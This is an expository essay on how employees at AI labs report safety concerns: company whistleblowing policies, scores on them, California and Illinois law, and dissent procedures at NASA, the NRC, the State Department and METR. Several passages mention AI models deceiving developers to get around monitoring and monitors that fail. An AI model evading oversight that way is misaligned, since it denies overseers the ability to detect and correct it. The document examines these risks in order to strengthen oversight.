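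## Reporting channels at AI labs and the laws behind them

A lab can share a near miss only if someone inside it speaks up. An engineer who doesn't trust her manager with the news needs an internal channel, a company route for raising concerns outside the management chain. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) describes the company's channel in detail. The policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" and promises much more to people who report misconduct.

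### A safety concern at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer thinks that the filter on a new model will fail within a month of release. OpenAI would like her to raise this first in ordinary discussion, such as a launch review, because judging such a concern takes a lot of background knowledge. If she is uncomfortable doing that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, she can go to the Compliance team at any time. She can also report it, anonymously if she wishes, through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. She doesn't need proof, because OpenAI promises to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs further attention.

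OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that could identify an anonymous reporter. Its compliance team can still ask the reporter questions through the Integrity Line, as long as the reporter comes back to read them. NASA's analysts, by contrast, need a pilot's name before they can ask a follow-up question, such as which chart was confusing.

Compliance then reviews her report with subject experts. They check whether the right people are making the decision, or have already made it, with enough information. They don't have to decide for themselves whether the filter will fail. If the right people have enough information, the reviewers can close the matter. They can also take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the engineer when the review is over, though OpenAI warns that employees won't always be completely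 satisfied with the result.

This works well if executives had never heard that the filter was fragile. It helps less if they had heard but judged the risk small, because Compliance can close the case without anyone testing the filter again. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reports that OpenAI mentions no right of appeal (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI also could not tell whether the experts come from inside or outside OpenAI. If they are insiders, the experts who know most about the filter may have built it.

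### When OpenAI investigates

OpenAI explicitly does not consider its review of a safety concern a formal investigation. A credible report of misconduct does get one:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a target | No stated deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance and subject experts, with no stated check |
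| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | A message when the review ends |
| Later check for retaliation | 30 to 45 days after closing, for some kinds of report | None stated |

AIWI counted the new deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but they don't apply to the reports that matter most for model safety, such as an employee's warning that a monitor has stopped recording.

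It is also hard for a reporter to know which of the two procedures applies. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but it lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern. If a team skips a required test, the right procedure seems to depend on whether the team did so intentionally, which a colleague often can't know. OpenAI asks people who are unsure whether something is misconduct to report it anyway. An engineer who wants a deadline therefore has a reason to report the skipped test as misconduct, even if that turns a technical worry into an accusation against her colleagues.

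OpenAI lets staff report to government agencies without telling the company first, but it treats disclosures to journalists differently. In its 2025 answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI chose the option stating that its policy broadly protects disclosures to outsiders when internal channels fail. The question gave accredited journalists as an example of outsiders, but OpenAI's added note mentioned only government agencies. The 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct and describes protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for staff in the European Union.

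### Anthropic's policy on framework breaches

*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reported that Anthropic was preparing to publish a policy of its own in late 2025. The policy covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, it is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct and legal violations under unpublished rules. Anonymous reports arrive through software from NAVEX, an outside company, and in the version AIWI reviewed, they went to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

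That officer has the authority and knowledge to correct a breach. But an engineer who thinks a risk assessment is wrong would be reporting the concern to one of the two people who approved the assessment.

In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. For example, an engineer who notices that an evaluation finished three days late could ask whether that counts before accusing anyone.

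Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's because it does not cover an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous even though Anthropic followed its framework. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing rules as a whole cover such concerns, as well as pressure to suppress them and misleading statements to regulators or evaluators. Only Anthropic's staff can check this against the internal policy.

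### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google's Code of Conduct lists several ways to raise concerns and bans retaliation, as the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025. In that year's survey, Google described the strictest deadlines of any lab, with an acknowledgement within 7 days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90. It said people who report concerns may go to leadership or regulators if the company misses a deadline. These terms would be excellent for a safety engineer, but the rule that contains them is not public.

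Meta gives staff a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy and publishes a summary of it. By mid-2026 it was also writing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, and every report will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. This would get warnings past middle managers, but it would also send them to an executive whose own work may be the subject of the complaint.

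xAI's unpublished policy appears to be the weakest of the five. In the 2025 survey, xAI listed only violations of law as reportable and set no deadlines. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it named no specific forms of retaliation that its policy forbids.

### What the scores measure

The Future of Life Institute scored these policies in November 2025 and again in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, which it drew mostly from an international standard, business guidelines and EU law. The ratings relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers, and an item with no information got a 0. The overall score is the average of five categories:

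| | November 2025 | July 2026 | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Monitoring of the system | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The five category columns give the July 2026 ratings.*

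The ranking of the top three companies means little. Google told the institute in 2026 that nothing had changed since the year before, yet its score rose by 0.7, more than twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in July. Google's score on one item, anonymous reporting that lets investigators and the person reporting write to each other, fell from 10 to 0.

OpenAI also dropped from 10 to 0 on that item, although its policy describes such a system. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6. But OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, which it promises only to people who report misconduct. For an engineer with a safety concern, both of those scores should be 0, and with all three changes OpenAI's overall score would be 4.8.

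Meta's score more than doubled, but some of the rise came from Meta starting to answer questions, not from better protection. Missing information counts as 0, and according to Fortune (2025), Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not respond to the 2025 survey. xAI sent no answers in 2026, so the institute reused the company's earlier ones.

The measures on which every company scored 0 are more informative than the ranking. No company got any credit for tracking how many reports it receives, how long investigations take or how often people who report problems suffer retaliation. Meta's score of 2 comes entirely from staff training. All nine companies in the July index, including four from China and Europe, also got 0 for checking on people who report problems for at least a year after an investigation. OpenAI checks on them after 30 to 45 days, which would miss later retaliation,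 such as a bad performance review months afterward.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI wants every lab to publish its whistleblowing policy and then its results. *AI Companies*, AIWI's open call to AI leaders, divides transparency into three levels. At level 0, a company only mentions that it has a policy. At level 1, it publishes the policy, and at level 2, it publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as outcomes, retaliation complaints and reporters' satisfaction.

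When AIWI drew up its comparison, before Anthropic's publication, only OpenAI had reached level 1 and no company had reached level 2. AIWI argues that publishing a reporting procedure does a company little harm, since it contains no trade secrets. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. A small lab would need to be careful with such statistics, because if it announced one complaint about biological testing, everyone on that team would wonder who had made it.

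The campaign has had some effect. AIWI assessed OpenAI's original three-page policy from 2024 and sent the company 13 recommendations. OpenAI's 13-page replacement wholly or partly met eight of them, although OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the recommendations arrived. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that another AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

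AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies and reported that a "large share" did not know or understand their employer's internal reporting system. It gives no numbers and doesn't explain how it chose the interviewees, so its evidence can't show whether this is more common at AI labs than elsewhere. The individual answers are more useful. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would have subtle, indirect consequences rather than lead to dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken training on how to report.

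A lab could fix the last problem cheaply by training everyone, because attendance would then reveal nothing. It could also test awareness by asking staff in a survey where they would report a skipped evaluation and whether they would expect an answer.

### Evidence from company hotlines

Whistleblowing hotlines have existed for much longer in other industries. In 2020, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch published a study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

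Companies with more reports had fewer fines, which suggests that the number of reports does not mainly measure wrongdoing. This fits the pattern in Edmondson's hospital units, where higher error counts probably reflected greater candour. Early reports may also have allowed managers to fix problems before a regulator noticed. But well-run companies might both encourage reporting and break fewer laws, in which case adopting their hotline would not produce the same results elsewhere. Fines and lawsuits also leave out dangers that are legal, which include much of what worries AI engineers.

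AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their reporting channels. But a company can't count losses it never discovered. If its hotline uncovered $8 million of fraud, auditors found $2 million, and another $10 million went unnoticed, the company would report 80% when the true figure was 40%.

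People who eventually report to the government usually try their employer first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips that lead to successful cases, found in 2021 that about three quarters of its award recipients had first raised the problem internally. This suggests that internal channels will receive many serious concerns before any regulator does. The figure doesn't show how often those channels fail, because it leaves out employees who had no reason to go to the SEC after their company fixed the problem.

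AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure alone doesn't support that warning. Suppose 900 employees report internally, 100 go straight to a regulator, and 5% of each group suffer retaliation. Internal reporters would account for 45 of the 50 cases, or 90%, even though both routes were equally risky.

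The law better supports the advice to be careful. The Supreme Court ruled in Digital Realty that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, don't protect someone who reports inside the company but not to the SEC. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask outside experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information.

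### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, was the first American state law with whistleblower protections specific to AI. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous reporting channel, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of state laws, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

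SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not stop them from disclosing certain information, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

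SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

A large developer must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The standard for using it is lower, because the employee needs only a good-faith belief. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director the report accuses.

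That quarterly duty gives a covered engineer a way around the five managers who stopped two thirds of warnings in the earlier example. But like a quarterly survey, it could miss the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so directors might read about a flaw only after the model had gone on sale.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy meets the main requirements but leaves out the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors and the annual notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may provide all of these in practice, but an engineer who reads only the policy would not know that the law entitles her to a monthly update on a catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025) welcomed the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace as a continuing reminder of those rights.

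SB 53's strongest protections for employees apply in court. If an engineer shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

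SB 53's weakest point is its definition of a covered employee. Someone who runs dangerous-capability tests is plainly covered, but an infrastructure engineer who knows that the monitor's logging software keeps crashing may not be, because managing catastrophic risk isn't her job. According to Transformer, an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition. Employees outside SB 53's definition can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law when they report a violation of SB 53, but it doesn't help them if there is no violation. OpenAI avoids this problem internally by letting all staff use its Integrity Line.

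From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports that covered employees have made to the state. This will be the first official count, but a low number wouldn't prove that little had gone wrong.

### Illinois, Europe and Congress

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois adopted a similar law on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's law already contains the same duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois requirements as going beyond California's. New York's law on frontier AI has no whistleblower provisions.

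The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and AIWI notes that this includes breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers staff, former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. In late 2025 the EU opened an online tool for confidential reports about AI. These rules offer little to an engineer in San Francisco, since OpenAI applies its EU terms only in member states where it has at least 50 employees.

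The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also puts mild pressure on labs to publish their whistleblower policies. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the policy every year and making it easy to find, perhaps on the company's website. Google signed the code and xAI signed its safety chapter, but neither has published a policy. This doesn't necessarily violate the code, which offers publication only as an example.

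The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it by late January 2026. Existing federal laws protect people who report financial wrongdoing, so an engineer with a safety concern might get some protection, but she would have to report it as a financial matter, such as her lab misleading investors about a model's safety.

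### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. SB 53 goes further by protecting reports of a catastrophic danger even where nobody has broken a rule. It also lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so a breach of the framework is now a breach of the law. Several serious concerns still fall outside it, or close to the edge:

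| What a covered employee has noticed | Has the lab broken SB 53? | Would SB 53 protect a report to the attorney general? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab skipped a test that its framework requires | Yes, if it is a large developer | Yes |
| A monitor was off for a weekend, and the framework has no rule about it | Probably not | Only if the gap created a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |
| The framework permits a release that she considers reckless | No | Only on the same condition |
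| A model gradually manipulates millions of users, harming each a little | Probably not | Probably not, because there is no single incident of a listed kind |

A lab writes its own framework and can change it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Even an employee who considers such a change very dangerous has no violation to report, because the new framework allows what the old one prohibited.

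Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that laws protecting reports about public health might cover some catastrophic risks but would less clearly cover risks from AI persuasion.

Model behaviour in tests is another gap. Under SB 53, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state. This doesn't apply in tests designed to provoke such deception. The exception is sensible, because otherwise labs would have a reason to stop running these tests, but they are also where an engineer is most likely to see the behaviour early.

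The hardest case is an engineer with weak evidence. In the earlier example, ten weak signs were alarming together, but none of the ten engineers could easily call her own 7% suspicion a specific and substantial danger. The law would protect someone who had gathered all the signs, but it gives much less protection to the engineers who would have to report them first.

Company policies cover weaker suspicions than California's statute, which protects engineers with strong evidence of catastrophe. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith, which could include someone who thinks a problem is only 7% likely. AIWI doubts that employees could enforce such promises in court, because American technology companies can usually dismiss employees at any time. An engineer with a vague early worry therefore mostly has to trust her employer.

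## Formal dissent and outside review that oblige leaders to answer

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Thiokol's managers backed them at first, then reversed the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

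### How Thiokol's engineers lost the argument

A presidential commission under William Rogers reconstructed the conference call. Thiokol first recommended against any launch below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes off the line. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

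The engineers had argued from a few damaged flights. The worst leak had come on the coldest flight, but another had come at 75°F, so the evidence looked inconclusive. The commission later examined all 24 flights with data, including the undamaged ones. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 300. If someone had been required to answer the engineers in writing and had a day to do it, they might have made that comparison before the launch.

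The managers also wanted proof that the launch was unsafe. The engineers could not prove that the joint would fail, but proof was the wrong test, because even a small chance of disaster can justify a delay. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 200 times as bad as waiting for a warmer day, NASA should wait whenever the chance of a loss is above 0.5%.

The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger never learned that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. A dissent procedure must therefore require anyone who rejects a warning to give reasons, and must ensure that the objection reaches the people above them.

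### The nuclear regulator's panels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has a procedure for employees who disagree with an established agency position on a technical matter. The employee files a Differing Professional Opinion, and the case goes through these steps:

1. She first tries to settle the matter with her supervisor.
2. She submits a signed form that sets out the agency's position, her own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt it.
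3. A programme manager checks that the case qualifies. A senior manager, usually the director of the office concerned, then appoints a small panel of people who had no part in the disputed decision. She can propose names for one of the seats.
4. The panel agrees a written summary of her concerns with her, investigates, and sends the director its conclusions.
5. The director gives her a written decision with reasons.
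6. She can appeal to the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them.

The NRC can publish the case file if the dissenting employee agrees. Agreeing on the summary at the start keeps the panel from answering an easier question than the one she asked. But the panel only advises the director, who makes the decision and whose own office may have taken the position she is disputing.

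Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a formal dissent in July 2013. He argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected his view in May 2014 and his appeal that September. He got two reasoned answers, more than Thiokol's engineers got, but the process took 14 months, and the plant kept running. A lab that releases models ten weeks apart would need a panel that could report within days, or a rule delaying each release until the panel reports.

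NRC staff file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. Employees whose supervisors agree with them never need a panel, so a low success rate wouldn't prove that the panels are biased. But some staff have gone around the agency's internal procedures. In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens over a flaw in the electrical supply of nearly all American reactors.

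The agency studied reprisals in 2018 and found that some employees who had used its formal dissent processes believed they had suffered for it. Such beliefs are hard to check. An employee who gets a poor appraisal after filing a dissent can't tell whether her manager is punishing her or would have rated her poorly anyway, and neither can colleagues who are deciding whether to file.

### NASA's second signature

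NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and engineers who wanted photographs of the damage could not get managers to request them. The accident board found that managers had again expected engineers to prove the situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and approve every exception to them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

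NASA adopted a version of this. Engineering, safety and medical officials outside a project's chain of command now have to agree before its manager can accept a significant safety risk. A person who disagrees with a decision can also declare a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and their separate positions, and take them to the next level of management and, if necessary, all the way to the Administrator.

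A NASA project manager can't fly without the technical authority's signature, so ignoring the technical authority holds up the flight. At the NRC, by contrast, the existing decision stays in place if a director ignores a dissent for a month.

The head of the agency can still overrule the authority, as Michael Griffin did in 2006. Before the shuttle Discovery's July flight, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" because foam might break off again. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin explained publicly that he was risking the vehicle, not the crew, so everyone knew who had accepted the risk and why. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't show he was right.

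NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that its reforms made flights safer. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a 67% chance of 22 safe flights without any improvement.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a simpler procedure since 1971, when the State Department created the Dissent Channel. A diplomat sends a signed message about a policy to the department's Policy Planning Staff, which passes it to senior leaders, with no independent panel involved. The long-standing rules provide for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and forbid reprisals.

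On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read the cable and replied. Kabul fell 23 working days after the diplomats sent the cable, before even the shorter deadline for a reply had passed. The channel let them bypass every layer of management, but Blinken only had to reply and was free to reject their advice.

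One of the first dissents came from Dhaka in April 1971, when Archer Blood, the consul general, forwarded a protest by 20 American officials against their government's silence over killings by the Pakistani army. The Nixon administration recalled him. Later dissenters have often signed in large groups, including about 1,000 people who opposed President Trump's travel ban in 2017. A long list of names makes it harder to punish any one person, but it adds little evidence if the signers all rely on the same argument. A lab's leaders would learn more from ten engineers who each added a sentence about what they had seen.

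### What METR saw at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can disagree with a lab without risking a job there. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

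METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, did not interview staff, and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could find gaps in Anthropic's argument, but not facts that the report's writers had left out or never heard. If an engineer knew that a monitor kept crashing but the report didn't mention it, METR would have had no way to find out.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. It had, however, left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review reported this judgment but did not describe the examples.

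For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR interviewed key employees and received written answers. It also interviewed staff for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Outside reviewers who get deeper access may be able to publish less of the evidence they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

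The same access led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An engineer who had been making that case internally would now have partial support from an outside body.

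### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

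Anthropic also gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Under the November study's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The point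 about authority is the stronger one, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report. METR's ability to publish still gives it some power, since Anthropic would have to explain publicly why it had ended the arrangement.

Funding creates a similar difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The Columbia board had the same worry when it asked that NASA headquarters, rather than the shuttle programme, fund the agency's technical authority.

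### The White House accord

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" (quoted in Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

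The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

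The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the first deadline with a signed contract and no audit. The dated commitments also don't include interviews with staff or publication of the findings. An auditor who reads only what management supplies will have the same blind spot as METR's October review.

### What leaders must do, and what the dissenter risks

| Procedure | What leaders must do | If leaders do nothing | Risk to the dissenter |
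|---|---|---|---|
| NRC panel | Appoint a panel, give written reasons, hear an appeal | The existing decision stands | Managers know who filed |
| NASA's technical authority | Get its agreement or take the dispute higher | The mission doesn't fly | Named, but objecting is part of the job |
| Dissent Channel | Send a substantive reply | The policy continues | Named, though often in a group |
| OpenAI's review of a safety concern | Check that the right people are deciding with enough information | The existing decision stands | She can stay anonymous |
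| METR inside Anthropic | Allow publication, with limited redactions | Anthropic's plans continue | METR signs the criticism, but colleagues may guess its source |

NASA's model puts the most pressure on leaders and the least on any individual, because the officials who object have separate managers and budgets. A lab could copy it by giving its evaluation team control of the test requirements, so that the people launching a product could not waive a test without that team's signature. An infrastructure engineer whose worry the evaluation team doesn't share would still need something like the NRC's panel, and she would have to sign her objection to get one.

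An embedded evaluator might spare her that. She could tell METR what she had seen, and METR could check it and raise it under its own name. But METR's researchers use Anthropic's laptops and tools, so Anthropic could presumably find out who had talked to them. Engineers elsewhere also have reason for caution. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute, and one of them had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator.

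## Political obstacles inside AI labs

A correct warning can hurt almost everyone who handles it. Executives may lose ground to a competitor, managers may miss a launch date, and the engineer who speaks up may lose her shares or her visa. Security staff, whose job is to keep information inside the company, may mistake her for a leaker. Whether a mechanism for gathering employees' warnings works depends partly on which of these people can block it.

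### What each group can lose

AI executives seldom deny that their technology is dangerous. Several have said so publicly for years, which does little harm to their own labs because a general warning applies to every lab. But an executive who receives a report that one model's monitor fails 30% of the time must either delay the model while competitors carry on, or release it and leave a record of having known about the problem. Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, but even an executive who would choose safety might prefer not to get the report in writing.

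Ignorance doesn't always protect directors from liability, though. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts can hold directors liable both for consciously ignoring serious warnings and for making no good-faith effort to set up a system that would bring them such warnings. In 2021 a Delaware judge let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors over the two 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged, among other things, that employees had no way to bring safety concerns to the board. The case settled for $237.5 million. Such suits rarely succeed, but they give directors a reason to want a reporting system, even if executives don't want one.

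Managers get blamed for delays. Suppose 5 of every 100 planned releases have a serious flaw, and engineers object to four of those five and to 19 of the 95 sound ones. A manager who delays whenever engineers object will delay 23 releases, 19 of them unnecessarily. In the other four cases, the team repairs the flaw and no incident follows, so those delays also look unnecessary. If a delay costs $1 million and an unrepaired flaw costs $50 million, the manager has spent $23 million to save $200 million, but the manager's superiors see only the 23 missed release dates.

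An engineer who loses her job may also lose large future payouts, as Transformer noted about OpenAI. An engineer on an H-1B visa normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. References also matter, because few companies train frontier models and their staff tend to know each other.

Shares also give employees a collective interest in their company's success. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. At the time, employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Money may not have been their main motive, since the board had barely explained its decision. But directors who want to act on a warning can't assume most staff will support them.

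Security staff may struggle to tell an engineer gathering evidence of a danger from a spy, since both may copy logs, open files outside their own projects and message people outside the company. OpenAI lists improper system access, unauthorised communication channels and removing internal information among its examples of security misconduct. Security staff will be in serious trouble if they miss a theft, but they may never find out that they mistook a worried engineer for a thief.

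### Good reasons for refusing

Some refusals stem mainly from concern about leaks, not self-protection. Labs hold real secrets, and leaks can damage safety work. In September 2026 The Information published an article about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it raised. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed deny being the source. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on models that humans can't monitor.

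Another fair complaint is about false alarms. In the example above, 19 of the 23 objections were wrong. Delaying was still worthwhile given the costs in that example, but it would not have been if an unrepaired flaw had cost only $5 million.

Leaders may also have heard the concern and decided not to act on it for good reasons. In its policy, OpenAI asks unhappy employees to consider whether a decision was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI says, disagreement alone doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. This test is reasonable, but an engineer can apply it only if someone tells her the reasoning behind the decision.

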